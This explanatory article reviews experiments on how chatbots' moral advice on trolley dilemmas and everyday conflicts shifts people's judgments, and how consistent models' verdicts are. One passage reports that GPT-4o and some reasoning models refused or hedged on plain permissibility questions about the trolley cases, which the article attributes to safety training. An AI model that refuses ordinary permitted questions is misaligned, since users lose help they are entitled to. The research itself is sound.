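# How language models' moral advice shifts people's judgments, and how long the shifts last

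## What it means for advice to shift a moral judgment

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to users. People use them as chatbots and ask them moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, whether a lie to a parent is excusable, or what they owe a former partner. Since December 2022, researchers have run experiments on how the replies affect the people who read them. Participants' judgments often shift towards the advice, and many participants do not notice how much. Only some of the experiments examine how long the shifts last.

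A shift is the difference between the judgment a person makes after reading the advice and the judgment they would have made without it. Researchers can observe only one of these, so they have to estimate the shift by comparison, and the comparison they choose limits what their experiment can show.

### How many people ask

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, according to a company statement in the Russian news report *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (ПРАЙМ, 2026). Most of them are not looking for advice on how to live. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of them. Of these conversations, 76% were about health, careers, relationships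 or money, and ethics was one of five topics that shared the rest. The ethics share probably undercounts moral questions, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and a worry about betraying a friend may well count as a relationship question.

Surveys give different figures because they ask about different things. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 10% of US adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice. In a May 2026 poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, reported by Newsday, 27% of Americans used chatbots for personal, emotional or social queries, a category that also included entertainment.

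Moral advice in the narrow sense is harder to count. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans about taking moral questions to chatbots. People who often took such questions to other, non-religious sources also took them to chatbots more often, so for many users the chatbot may be one adviser among several. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes people who relied on an AI more heavily, repeatedly asking it in long conversations whether they were doing the right thing and adopting its verdicts as their own standards.

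### The switch and the footbridge

Many of the experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which killing or harming one person would save several others. The two best known come from the trolley problem. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, there is no side track, but the bystander can stop the trolley by pushing a large man off a bridge onto the rails, which will kill him.

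In both the switch and footbridge cases, one person dies and five live, yet people answer them differently. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, and the switch was more acceptable in every country. The 51% is higher than you would expect from the usual summary that most people accept the switch and reject the push, but the visitors selected themselves, and about a third were young, college-educated men. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of the push has risen over the decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990.

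Awad and colleagues point to two features to explain the difference. The death on the side track is a side effect, which the bystander foresees but does not need, whereas the plan on the bridge fails without the large man's body. Pushing him also takes personal force. A third case, the loop, partly separates the two features. The bystander diverts the trolley onto a track where one worker's body stops it, so the death is arguably a means, but causing it takes no personal force. Acceptance in the loop case averaged 72%, nine points below the switch and 21 above the push.

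A utilitarian judgment depends on the total balance of good and bad outcomes. Five lives outweigh one in both cases, so a utilitarian will normally pull the switch and push the man. A deontological judgment depends on duties or prohibitions, such as a ban on killing, even when breaking them would save more people. Followers of Immanuel Kant reject the push because it uses a human being as a mere means. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) note in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* that the switch is more ambiguous for them. One deontologist may refuse to kill at all, while another allows a death that is only a side effect.

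Researchers often sort answers to these dilemmas into two categories. In *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, for example, a "yes" to the sacrifice counts as a utilitarian judgment and a "no" as a deontological one. These labels describe the answer, not the reasoning behind it. Someone may say yes to the switch on deontological grounds, and someone may say yes to the push because killing bothers them little, without caring much about the five. So if advice raises the share of people who accept the push, it has changed their verdict on the push but hasn't necessarily made them utilitarians. One response to this problem is process dissociation, a method that estimates the two inclinations separately.

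The two cases also differ in how far advice can shift opinion. Because 81% already accept the switch, advice in its favour can win over at most the remaining 19%. Opinion on the push is more evenly divided, so it can move a long way in either direction.

### Three ways to measure a shift

One method is to give two groups opposite advice. Krügel and colleagues randomly assigned participants to read one of two kinds of answer that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Random assignment should have made the groups much alike beforehand, so a clear difference between their later judgments is an effect of the advice. Comparing opposite advice makes an effect easier to detect, but the experiment had no group that judged the case without advice.

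Comparing two groups given opposite advice can show that the advice mattered, but not how much each piece of advice changed people's judgments. Suppose 100 people read advice to push the man, and 60 of them then call the push right. Another 100 read advice against pushing, and 30 of them call it right. The effect of each piece of advice depends on how many of 100 similar people would have accepted the push without reading anything. If 30 would have, the advice in favour raised approval by 30 people and the advice against had no effect. If 60 would have, the advice against lowered approval by 30 people and the advice in favour had no effect. If 45 would have, each piece of advice moved 15 people. If 70 would have, even the advice in favour lowered approval.

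Lopsided influence of this kind does occur. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that people conform more to majorities who give deontological answers than to majorities who judge by consequences. A study of food preferences, *Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods*, included a group that learned of no norm, so the effect of each norm can be measured separately. Three days later, the average rating of unhealthy foods was 3.95 in the group that learned of a norm favouring healthy food, 4.81 in the group that learned of a norm favouring unhealthy food, and 4.60 in the group that learned of none. The first group was 0.65 below the group with no norm and the second was 0.21 above it, so most of the gap between them came from the healthy norm.

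That third group is a control condition. In chatbot experiments, its members either get no advice or have an unrelated conversation. The unrelated conversation is the stricter comparison because it also accounts for any effect that chatting itself has on people's answers.

A researcher cannot safely save money by borrowing the missing baseline from an earlier study, because the level of acceptance varies a good deal between countries and also depends on who is answering. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* compared online participants whom a recruitment company had vetted with participants it had blocked. Answers to the two trolley cases differed by 62 percentage points in the vetted group and by 21 in the blocked group. The control group therefore has to come from the same pool as the advised groups and answer the same questions.

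The remaining method is to ask the same person for a judgment before and after the advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of events, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a scale from one to nine. Each person then discussed some events with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and others with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98. After the neutral conversations, it fell only from 5.58 to 5.55. Because this method compares each person's ratings with their own earlier ones, it can detect a modest change in a small sample.

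In a before-and-after comparison, though, regression to the mean can look like an effect of advice. Extreme ratings are often extreme partly by chance, so they tend to move back towards the middle when people are asked again, even without advice. The chatbot pushed ratings in the same direction, arguing for lower ratings when they were above five and higher ratings when they were below five. The stability of the neutral events doesn't rule out this problem, because their ratings averaged close to the middle of the scale, where upward and downward drift would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses did rule it out.

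### Percentage points and Cohen's d

When participants answer yes or no, researchers usually state a shift in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. The drop from 81% acceptance of the switch to 51% acceptance of the push is 30 percentage points. This is easy to confuse with the relative drop, which is 37 percent because 30 is 37 percent of 81.

Ratings need a different measure, because half a point means one thing on a five-point scale and another on a hundred-point scale. Cohen's d expresses the difference in units of how much people vary:

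d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's rating and the average. In the food study, the groups with opposite norms differed by 0.86 points, and the standard deviation was about one point. The study reports a d of 0.87, which is large by the convention that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group rates unhealthy food higher than about four-fifths of the lower group do.

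Comparing d across study designs is a poor way to tell which effect is larger. The same half-point shift yields a larger d among people who mostly agree with each other than among people who don't, because their ratings are less spread out and d divides by that spread. Some before-and-after studies instead divide by the spread of the changes, which can produce a much bigger number from the same data.

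### Asking again after a delay

Most of these measurements happen within minutes of the advice, when a different answer could have several explanations. The participant may have changed their mind, or may be giving the answer they think the researchers expect. They may also have one fluent argument fresh in memory and have had no time to think of a reply.

Psychologists who study conformity faced this problem long before chatbots existed. *Moral conformity in a digital world* gives two classic reasons why people conform to a group: they want its approval, or they believe it knows better. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* makes a related distinction between public compliance, which fades once the pressure is gone, and private acceptance, which lasts. Researchers can tell them apart by asking again later. In that study, 37 children saw how their peers had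 rated the attractiveness of faces. A day later, they still gave higher ratings to faces their peers had rated higher than they had, but there was no such effect for faces their peers had rated lower.

Teng and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of conformity typically disappeared within about three days. But the d of 0.87 in the food study comes from ratings made three days after participants learned of the norm, so a three-day delay does not dependably rule out conformity. Teng and colleagues waited 14 to 16 days, and 47 of their 53 participants returned. Ratings that the chatbot had argued down were then 6.81, compared with 6.98 just after the conversation. They describe the effect in their abstract as growing stronger, but the difference between those two ratings was not statistically significant, so it is safer to say that the shift lasted two weeks.

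A long delay creates other problems. Participants drop out, and the ones who return may differ from the ones who don't. Friends and news reports also have time to influence them, so the control group has to wait just as long before it answers again. Waiting helps less with the effects of memory, because someone who recalls having called the push acceptable two weeks ago may repeat the answer to be consistent, without thinking about the case again. Researchers can check for this by asking some advised participants the question for the first time at the follow-up, but they then need a larger sample.

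## ChatGPT's contradictory advice on the trolley problem

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. Krügel and colleagues then showed these answers to people in the United States who were about to judge the switch case or the footbridge case. Participants' judgments tended to follow the advice, especially in the footbridge case, but most said they would have judged the same way without it.

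### Six answers to one question

The researchers worded the question in several ways, such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?", and started a new conversation each time. They kept three answers for the sacrifice and three against it. Because the question was general, they could use the same six answers with either trolley case.

*The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), an early version of the researchers' paper, states that ChatGPT "would randomly argue for or against the sacrifice". The answers may have varied by chance, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random and can answer an identical question differently. But the wording of the questions also changed, and ChatGPT may have been responding to that. A user who repeats a question word for word may notice the contradiction if the answers vary by chance, but will get the same answer again and have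 no reason to doubt it if they depend on the wording. Because the researchers picked three answers on each side, their experiment doesn't show how often ChatGPT took either one.

### How far the verdicts moved

A week later, the researchers recruited 1,851 US residents online and paid each $1.25 for about five minutes. Each person read one trolley case and a screenshot containing one of the six answers, then said whether the sacrifice was right. Some participants learned that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human", while others read the same words credited to "a moral advisor". Two cases, two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each answer make 24 conditions. The main analysis pools the three versions, leaving eight groups averaging about 96 people.

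*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a follow-up by the same authors, found that most people's judgments about the footbridge matched the advice they read, whether the source they saw was ChatGPT or the moral advisor. With ChatGPT as the source, 63% of those who read advice in favour of the sacrifice called the push right, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it. With the moral advisor as the source, the figures were 72% and 17%.

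Advice also shifted people's judgments in the switch dilemma. The paper measures the strength of the evidence with z-values, which divide a difference by its statistical uncertainty. Researchers usually treat values beyond 1.96 as significant. In the switch dilemma, z was 3.76 for advice from ChatGPT and 3.74 for advice from the moral advisor. In the footbridge dilemma, it was 5.37 and 9.94. The effect was weaker in the switch dilemma, where advice in favour probably had fewer people left to persuade.

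Krügel and colleagues conclude that the advice had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from ChatGPT. That is a fair description of the results for the switch dilemma, but less so for the footbridge dilemma. There, opposite advice produced a gap in judgments of 38 percentage points when it was attributed to ChatGPT and 55 when it was attributed to a moral advisor. The difference between those gaps just missed significance (p = 0.054), which is poor evidence that there is no difference. When they repeated the footbridge experiment in May 2023, the gap was again smaller for ChatGPT, at 43 points against 57. (They also found that removing the reasons from the advice made no reliable difference.) Naming ChatGPT may therefore weaken the effect of the advice on footbridge judgments by a quarter or a third, but most of the effect remains.

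Other research also suggests that people can think less of advice because it comes from a machine and still be swayed by it. In *A moral Turing test*, participants were less likely to agree with a moral judgment when they believed that an AI had produced it, regardless of who had written it. But in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), participants followed AI-generated advice to be dishonest, even when they were told its source.

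### The authors' earlier AI advisers

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl had reason to expect disclosure to have little effect. For *Zombies in the Loop?* (2021), they had run three online experiments in which participants imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one scenario, a recruiter thinks the stranger is the better candidate but feels an obligation to the friend. An adviser then says either that favouring the friend is ethically acceptable or that it is unacceptable. The AI adviser existed only as a description in the questionnaire, and it gave a bare recommendation.

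In one experiment, the algorithm was described as imitating impartial human advisers. The share of participants who favoured the friend rose from 20% with advice that this was unacceptable to 34% with advice that it was acceptable. With an impartial human adviser, the share rose from 23% to 43%, and the two advisers' effects did not differ significantly. In another experiment, participants followed the algorithm's advice even though they had learned that nobody knew what it would be based on.

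The last experiment replaced the impartial adviser with a convicted criminal, or with an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals. Participants disregarded the convict's advice, but the algorithm's advice still influenced them even though they knew whom it imitated.

A related study, *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), tested whether people correct a machine's bad decisions in a game about dividing money. Participants tended to take advantage of those decisions instead. In their September talk *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) called the human who supervises a machine "a placebo rather than a panacea". That claim is broader than their experiments, which tested brief, unfamiliar tasks. A doctor or recruiter who works with the same system every day has more chances to learn where it fails.

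### Did people notice the influence?

After participants gave their verdict, Krügel and colleagues asked whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. This figure alone is weak evidence that people missed the influence.

Suppose that 45 of every 100 people would approve of the push without advice. Advice in favour persuades 20 of the other 55, raising approval to 65%, while advice against dissuades 20 of the 45, lowering it to 25%. The gap between the groups is 40 points, slightly more than the 38 points ChatGPT's advice produced on the footbridge. Yet 80 of the 100 people in each group would have given the same verdict without advice, and would be correct to say that the advice made no difference to it.

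The real evidence comes from calculating the verdict each participant implied they would have given without advice. The researchers kept the actual verdict if the participant said it would have been the same, and reversed it if not. In the example above, this reverses 20 verdicts in each group, which returns approval to 45% in both and removes the gap.

When asked how they would have judged without the advice, participants who had read advice in favour of the sacrifice were still more likely to say they would have approved of it than those who had read advice against it. This held in both trolley cases and for both sources, ChatGPT and the moral advisor (p < 0.01 each time). The gap between the groups' hypothetical judgments was significantly smaller than the gap between their actual judgments only for the moral advisor's advice on the footbridge case. Random assignment should have made the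 groups' judgments without advice about equal, so many participants must have misreported what they would have said. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people adopted ChatGPT's position as their own and underestimated its influence.

Hindsight might explain this. Once people reach a verdict, it can seem obvious, and they struggle to imagine having thought anything else. They would still be underestimating the influence, but the mistake would have little to do with chatbots, since a newspaper column could cause it just as well. The hypothetical gap also appeared with the moral advisor, which fits this explanation.

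The wish to look consistent is a bigger problem for the authors' conclusion. A participant may know that a chatbot changed their mind but prefer not to admit it to a researcher a minute later. Only 67% of participants thought the others would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. The authors take this as a sign of overconfidence, but people protecting their image might give the same answers, since calling strangers suggestible doesn't make them look bad themselves.

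Careless answers could also leave a gap. If the 20% who said they would have judged differently had clicked at random, a 38-point gap would shrink only to about 23 points. A group without advice would have shown how much the hypothetical verdicts differed from real unadvised ones, but not why. The finding that participants underestimated the advice's influence is therefore plausible, but it rests on one question asked afterward.

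### The people left out of the analysis

The researchers analysed only 767 of their 1,851 participants. After the verdict, everyone had to identify who had given the advice and which side it had taken, and the researchers excluded the 1,084 people who got either wrong. In the 2021 experiments, only about 20% had failed the comprehension question. The researchers had committed to the exclusion rule before collecting any data, so they didn't choose it to improve the result.

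The questions came after random assignment and the advice, so dropping people based on their answers can make the groups different again. For example, people who follow advice may remember it better than people who reject it.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the advice has no effect, and half of each group approves of the push. Suppose also that 60% of people whose verdict matches the advice pass the questions, compared with 30% of people whose verdict contradicts it. Among 100 people who read advice in favour, 30 of the 50 approvers and 15 of the 50 others would remain, so approval in the analysis would be 67%. In the group that read advice against, it would be 33%. The advice would appear to have caused a gap of 33 points despite having no effect, and 45% of participants would have passed, close to the 41% in the actual experiment. Nothing suggests that people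 in the experiment remembered advice they agreed with this much better, but only an analysis of all 1,851 people could rule it out. That analysis would also have a drawback, because people who skipped the advice can't respond to it, and including them would make its effect look smaller.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, but this seems less of a worry. One study in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* gave 752 US adults a dilemma about a veterinarian who infects animals with deadly diseases to save many others. Some were pressured towards one answer, others towards the opposite answer, and the rest towards neither. The study found no evidence that the pressure changed their answers.

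Because there was no control group, it is also unclear which side's advice caused most of the 38-point gap. The authors write that most people disapprove of pushing, which would mean that the advice in favour overturned the majority view, but they didn't check whether most of their own participants disapproved.

Participants in the trolley experiment only read a screenshot of another person's conversation with ChatGPT, so they couldn't object, add details or ask for the other side. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment with live conversations. Participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or a human adviser, or received no advice, and then made a decision with real consequences. They found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, but donations did not differ between the three groups. A shift in verdicts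 may therefore not carry over to behaviour. This doesn't refute the trolley result, because a donation is a different kind of choice, and the effects of advisers who argued in different directions could have cancelled out in the averages.

Krügel and colleagues did not retest participants later, so their experiment does not show how long the influence lasted. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines whether such an influence can last for weeks.

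### A Japanese version with unadvised judgments

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, measured the missing baseline by asking 111 people in Japan to judge both trolley cases without advice in January 2024. Of these, 50.5% approved of sacrificing one person in the switch case and 22.5% in the footbridge case. In February, 1,814 other people each read advice and then answered one of four questions, two of which were the trolley cases. The other two concerned money and the choice of a surgeon. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote the advice, which Ikeda attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. Eight students had rated the texts beforehand so that the advice for each side of a question would be about equally persuasive.

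In the switch dilemma, participants' judgments shifted towards the advice, whichever source they saw. Ikeda detected no effect in the footbridge dilemma (p = 0.306). The American results showed the opposite pattern, with a larger shift in the footbridge dilemma.

Ikeda suggests that the difference came to light only because the Japanese study had a control condition, but a gap like the one in the United States would have shown up without one. About 450 people read advice on the footbridge, half of it in favour of pushing and half against, and those two groups can be compared directly. Something else must explain the conflict. Ikeda also suggests that logical arguments have little effect on the strong negative feeling that pushing someone provokes, perhaps especially in Japan. Other possible explanations are that the advice was different, in another language and from a newer model, and that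 Ikeda kept everyone in the analysis, while Krügel and colleagues dropped the majority who failed their questions. Inattentive readers can't fully explain the conflict, though, because readers from the same pool did respond to advice on the switch.

The Japanese result makes a shift of 38 points unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. With about 113 people in each group, a shift of ten points could easily go unnoticed.

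The baseline is also weaker than it looks. Ikeda did not randomly assign people to the advised and unadvised groups, and the unadvised participants took part in a separate survey several weeks earlier. They answered all four questions along with several other questionnaires, and they judged the switch just before the footbridge, which may have influenced their answer about the footbridge. The comparison between opposite pieces of advice is sound, but estimates of how much each piece changed people's judgments are less reliable.

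Ikeda also asked the advised participants how they would have answered without advice, and looked for traits associated with a changed answer. Age, gender and trust in AI showed no association. People who find decisions hard and often second-guess them reported more change, though the association was weak. Because the study measured only the changes people reported, these participants may just be more willing to say they could have answered differently.

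### Do chatbots still contradict themselves?

The advice in the American experiment came from the first public version of ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues reported in their follow-up that ChatGPT had since learned to recognise the trolley problem and no longer took a side.

ChatGPT soon took sides again, at least when asked for a yes or no. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put each trolley case 1,000 times to two OpenAI models from 2024. They named the dilemma, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and told the model to answer only yes or no and give the number of deaths. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and most of its other answers avoided the question. The wording never changed, so rephrasing can't explain this variation, though it might have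 explained the variation in 2022. The second model, o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before responding, answered yes to pulling the lever 99.2% of the time.

On the footbridge, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini did 40.1% of the time. GPT-4o was therefore inconsistent on the switch case but consistent on the footbridge, and the reverse was true of o1-mini. Pfeffer and colleagues emphasised the direction of the change, asking whether models that are better at logic might also favour utilitarian answers because counting lives is easier than weighing rights. But they tested only two models, with one wording per case, and called for broader research.

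*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, March 2026) repeated the test with four OpenAI models and varied the wording. The table gives the percentage of yes answers (approving of the sacrifice) for three versions of the question.

| Case and model | Dilemma named, "Should I …?" | Dilemma described, "Should I …?" | Dilemma named, "Is it morally permissible …?" |
|---|---|---|---|
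| Switch, GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 (reasoning) | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o mostly stopped hesitating about the switch when Himmelreich described the case or asked what was permissible. He attributes its low score on the original wording mostly to safety training, which makes the model refuse or hedge when a user seems to want advice about killing someone. The reasoning models often refused to answer the original question about the footbridge, so much of what they would say about that case was hidden. GPT-4o-mini scored perfectly on the switch, but it still said yes 91% of the time when Himmelreich reversed the labels so that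 yes meant leaving the lever alone, so its perfect score doesn't indicate firm principles.

GPT-4o's answers to the original switch question also changed over time. On 5 March, 30% of them were yes. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered yes only 14% of the time. Users would have had no way of knowing about this shift, which Himmelreich suspects came from a change in the software around the model, such as its safety filters.

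Newer models look steadier on famous cases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models current in spring 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. All five approved of flipping the switch, and only Gemini approved of pushing someone. When Madur asked each question three times, a model's verdict varied on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios. Rewording changed the verdict in at most one of ten pairs of questions. But three repetitions are few, and Madur ran three of the models at a setting that suppresses random variation. The trolley problem also almost certainly appears many times in the models' training data, so steady answers may reflect memorization.

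Everyday conflicts are a harder test. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four slightly older models who was at fault in 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When asked again about the same story, the models changed their verdict 4% to 13% of the time. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repetition alone would. Retelling the story from a different point of view without changing the conflict altered 24.3%. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) also reports significant inconsistency in several models, even when the researchers told them to stay within one school of moral thought.

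The contradiction Krügel and colleagues found has therefore diminished on the trolley problem, but not on the kind of question people bring to chatbots. Two friends who describe the same quarrel differently may still get opposite verdicts.

### When the advice always points the same way

Krügel and colleagues treated consistency as a minimum requirement for a moral adviser. ChatGPT's advice was inconsistent, so they concluded that it threatened to corrupt its users' judgment. But consistent advice could shift a whole population's judgment in one direction, as their footbridge figures illustrate. Suppose everyone consults ChatGPT and responds as their participants did. If the advice favors each side half the time, about 44% of people will approve of the push, the average of 63% and 25%. Each person's verdict will depend partly on luck, but the errors will largely cancel out across the population.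 Approval will instead be 63% if the advice always favors the push and 25% if it always opposes it. One company's choice of a default answer, or an accident of training, could therefore create a 38-point difference between two otherwise similar societies.

These numbers come from a selected group who read one screenshot, and the Japanese result shows that they may not generalize. The reasoning doesn't depend on their exact size, because any influence that shifts everyone's judgment in the same direction adds up, even if its effect on each person is small.

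Consistent advice is also harder to question. People who get opposite answers have a reason to distrust both, but they may assume that a confident answer is correct if they get it every time. Himmelreich considers a fixed utilitarian default possibly more worrying than the gradual shift that Pfeffer and colleagues suspected, because a default stays the same whatever the details of a case and reaches a great many users who tend to defer to it. Pfeffer and colleagues add that people trust ChatGPT as a brand and assume that updates are improvements, so they may follow it when its moral position changes. They also fear a feedback loop in which models pick up a moral leaning from what people write and then strengthen it in their answers.

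In the 2026 tests, four of Madur's five models approved of the switch and rejected the push, which is the usual human pattern, so their advice was not simply utilitarian. Such advice would confirm what many users already think and encourage those who disagree to change their minds. In the international survey by Awad and colleagues, those who disagree would be the 19% who reject the switch and the roughly half who accept the push. The likely result is less disagreement, with no general move towards utilitarianism.

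On other questions, the models tend to agree with each other but differ from people. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study led by Penn State researchers in which language models decided which of several patients should receive a single donated kidney. The models prioritized different characteristics than people do. They also showed little of the indecision that people express when neither choice is clearly right, so a user would get no hint that the question was close.

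## Whether the reasons in the advice matter

ChatGPT's answers in December 2022 contained arguments as well as verdicts. Someone who read one and then approved of the push may have found the argument convincing or followed the verdict without weighing the argument much. In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tried to separate these possibilities by leaving the argument out of half of the advice. People followed the advice about as readily without the argument as with it.

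### Footbridge advice without an argument

The new experiment used only the footbridge case. Participants saw what looked like a screenshot of ChatGPT 3.5 recommending either pushing the man or leaving him alone. Only half of the groups saw a short justification with the recommendation. As before, Krügel and colleagues attributed the advice to ChatGPT for some participants and to a moral advisor for others. Varying the recommendation, the source, and whether there was a justification produced eight groups, with about 159 people in each if the sample of 1,269 was divided evenly.

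When advice attributed to ChatGPT included an argument, 70% of participants accepted the push after advice in favour and 27% after advice against. Without an argument, 77% accepted it after advice in favour, but a seven-point difference between groups of this size could easily be chance. Adding an argument also made no detectable difference to the moral advisor's influence.

With 159 people in each group, the difference between 70% and 77% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Adding an argument to ChatGPT's advice in favour of pushing could therefore have lowered acceptance by as much as 17 points or raised it by as much as three. This is good evidence that the argument did not greatly increase acceptance, at least when the advice favoured pushing.

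The gap between advice for and against is a better measure of total influence, but it is harder to compare across conditions because the comparison combines the uncertainty of four groups. For ChatGPT alone, an experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 20 points in the gap. Pooling ChatGPT and the moral advisor lowers that to about 14 points. If the argument were responsible for a quarter of ChatGPT's 43-point gap, or about 11 points, the experiment could easily have missed it. So the result supports the claim that a verdict alone is enough to move many people, but not the stronger claim that the argument contributes nothing.

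### A cheap way out of the dilemma

Advice swayed participants even without an argument, although Krügel and colleagues had thought that good arguments were the likeliest reason for people to follow a chatbot, which has no moral authority. They proposed instead that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Both options on the footbridge are unpleasant, and thinking about them longer doesn't make either one better. A recommendation lets the participant settle on an answer and stop deliberating. Because participants also followed the moral advisor when it gave no reasons, Krügel and colleagues regard this as a general weakness that chatbots make worse by making advice easy to get on almost any question.

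*Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, states this explanation more cautiously than before, saying only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma". The caution is warranted because the experiment did not measure whether people wanted to escape. The researchers inferred that motive from the absence of a difference, which at least two other explanations also predict.

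One possible explanation is that participants already knew the arguments. Almost anyone can work out that five deaths are worse than one, or that it is wrong to kill an innocent man, and a bare "push him" may be enough to bring the first argument to mind. Participants would then be responding to reasons they supplied themselves. The footbridge case has no missing facts to supply, but if this explanation is right, written arguments should matter more when they contain something the reader doesn't know. That fits the evidence that facts drive much of the change when chatbots argue against conspiracy beliefs.

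The other explanation is that people treat a verdict as a hint about the right answer. Someone without a settled view may reasonably give some weight to the opinion of an adviser who seems to have considered the case. Deferring in this way needn't be an attempt to avoid thinking. Comparing ChatGPT's advice with a coin toss would help to separate the two explanations, because a coin toss also lets people stop deliberating but gives them no information about which answer is right. If people followed the coin as readily as ChatGPT, the explanation that they want to escape deliberation would look much stronger.

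### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

In the last of three experiments in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 663 people in the UK judged an everyday dilemma, chatted with a model and judged the dilemma again. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would fetch $300 online. The model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that participants knew as "AdviceAI", always recommended the selfish option. It gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if they are sold too cheaply. The advice without reasons restated the dilemma to keep its length similar to the rest, a precaution missing from the footbridge experiment.

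On a 100-point scale, advice without reasons moved people 6.94 points towards the selfish option. Landes and colleagues detected no additional effect of good reasons, and conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough". However, the average shift across the two groups was 8.4 points, which implies a shift of about ten points for the group that read good reasons. Based on the published statistics, the margin of error on this three-point difference is about four points either way, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect.

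The version without reasons still included the two offers, $200 from the uncle and $300 from the website, and the extra $100 is the main reason to break the promise. So the participants who already knew the argument are a problem for this experiment as well.

The absurd reasons backfired, moving people 6.93 points away from the recommendation. Participants must have read the justification closely enough to notice that it was ridiculous. A simple version of the escape explanation doesn't easily account for this, because absurd advice offers just as easy a way out and people didn't take it. Landes and colleagues had not predicted the backfire when they registered the study, so the result needs to be replicated.

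Their second experiment gives some reason to doubt that people treat the advice as a hint. Before giving the advice being tested, AdviceAI answered some of the participants' own questions, either sensibly or uselessly. The useless version told one person whose teammates weren't contributing to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated this version as far less trustworthy, yet its later advice, which was sensible, influenced them about as much. If they had been treating the verdict as a clue from a knowledgeable source, the useless answers should have made it less influential. But the later advice came with reasons, so people may have judged it on those. The experiment didn't test whether a verdict without reasons would still influence people who had just seen the adviser give useless answers.

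In the experiment that compared advice with good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons, participants reported rethinking their answers more after good reasons than after none, but the researchers did not detect a larger shift in their judgments. These self-reports therefore don't establish whether the reasons matter.

### An experiment in which reasons did help

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, report the opposite result. They assigned 165 people to four groups. One group answered 18 dilemmas without influence, and another heard six actors give their answers in a video call. The other two groups heard recordings of a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. For one group the voice gave only an answer, and for the other it added one or two sentences of moral philosophy. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the recordings gave answers that went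 against the usual moral view.

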